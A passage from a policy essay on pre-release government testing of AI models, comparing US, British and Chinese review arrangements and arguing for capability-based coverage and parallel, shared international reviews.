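The British institute can't delay a release, so testing in sequence would mostly have hurt the institute. Suppose American agencies take 30 days and the institute wants another 30. A developer that waits for both reviews can release its model on day 60. If it waits only for the American review, it can release on day 30, but the institute gets no time with the model before the public does. At the invented figure of $20 million per day of delay, waiting for the second review would cost up to $600 million, so most developers would probably skip it.

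The security argument justifies only a head start for American officials long enough to find and patch the worst flaws, which could be much shorter than a full review. If a model can find flaws in American government systems, officials will want to fix them before anyone else has the model. Each additional testing site is also another place from which someone could steal the model.

### Approval before release in China

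China goes further than either country by requiring approval before a company can open a chatbot to the public. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect on August 15, 2023, require a security assessment and an algorithm filing for any service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, has to accept the service and add it to a public register before it launches.

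The first approvals came in batches. Baidu, SenseTime, Baichuan, Zhipu and several other companies opened their chatbots to the public around August 31, 2023, and Baidu's Ernie Bot immediately topped Apple's Chinese download chart. Alibaba, which had been testing its chatbot with invited users since the spring, opened it 13 days after Baidu, on September 13.

The regulator didn't explain the order. Alibaba may have filed later, answered questions more slowly or been unlucky, and outsiders couldn't tell which because they had no record of filing dates. The Measures also set no time limit for the security assessment.

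The system has since become more routine. The regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year. Technical guidance from February 2024 gave companies numerical targets, such as refusing at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of acceptable ones. A national standard replaced this guidance in November 2025. An app that only connects to a registered model now goes through a simpler registration with local officials.

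China publishes its pass marks, which is an improvement on the American arrangement, where developers can't see the threshold. But the Chinese tests deal largely with political and other forbidden content, so passing them reveals little about whether a model can hack a power station. They also cover only services for the public in mainland China, so a model offered only abroad doesn't need registration. An American regulator therefore can't substitute Chinese registration for its own review.

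### Covering models by capability and by market

The simplest way to treat these groups fairly is to choose which models to review by what they can do, regardless of who made them or whether their weights are open. Officials would have to screen more models to find the dangerous ones, but screening is cheap. If three days of standard tests are enough to show that a model is well below the threshold, screening 40 models a year would take 120 days, or a third of one team's time. At the earlier estimate of $4.5 million a year per team, that would cost about $1.5 million.

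A country could then apply its review to every covered model that a company wants to sell there, including foreign ones. This is the useful part of the Chinese system. If A is American and B is Chinese, and both wait 30 days before selling to American customers, A keeps its lead in the American market.

Review on entry has two weaknesses. First, a Chinese developer might refuse to cooperate, though officials can run the tests without its help once it publishes the weights. They could bar American cloud companies from selling access to the model until the tests are finished. Second, individuals could still download the model, so the rule would do more to protect fair competition for business customers than to protect the public from criminals.

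The other weakness is in third countries. If A has to finish its American review before selling anywhere, it waits 30 days to enter Brazil, while B can sell there at once and no American rule can make it wait. How much A loses depends on how far ahead it is, and on the estimates above it would usually keep most of its lead.

### Two reviews at the same time

When two countries both want to test a model, they can shorten the developer's wait by starting their reviews at the same time. Two 30-day reviews would then take 30 days instead of 60. This would also prevent a rival that needs only one review from gaining 30 days on the developer.

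Sharing results can save testers' time too. Suppose that 20 of each country's 30 days of tests are the same, another invented figure:

| Arrangement | Both reviews finish | Total days of testing |
|---|---|---|
| In sequence, nothing shared | Day 60 | 60 |
| In sequence, the second country accepts the shared tests | Day 40 | 40 |
| In parallel, nothing shared | Day 30 | 60 |
| In parallel, with the shared tests divided between the countries | Day 20 | 40 |

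In the last row, each country runs ten days of the shared tests and ten days of its own. Teams are scarce at CAISI, so saving 20 days of testing per model may matter as much as finishing earlier.

Drug regulators in the United States and the EU accept each other's factory inspections, but each still decides for itself whether to approve a drug. Since 2019 the FDA has also run Project Orbis, in which several countries review the same cancer drug at about the same time. AI regulators could similarly share measurements while making their own decisions. For example, Britain might accept an American finding that a model completed six out of ten network attacks, but disagree about whether that was too dangerous.

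Countries would first have to agree on what to measure. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that governments, and even American states, disagree on key definitions and on which models their rules should cover. Some hacking tests are classified, so full sharing is realistic only between close allies. The joint report on Kimi K3 suggests that the United States and Britain can share fully, at least when the model comes from a third country.

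Both countries should test the same version, identified by the same fingerprint, and a pause in one review shouldn't pause the other. If the United States still wants to go first for security reasons, it could start five days earlier. The American review would then end on day 30 and the British one on day 35, so the developer would wait five extra days instead of 30.
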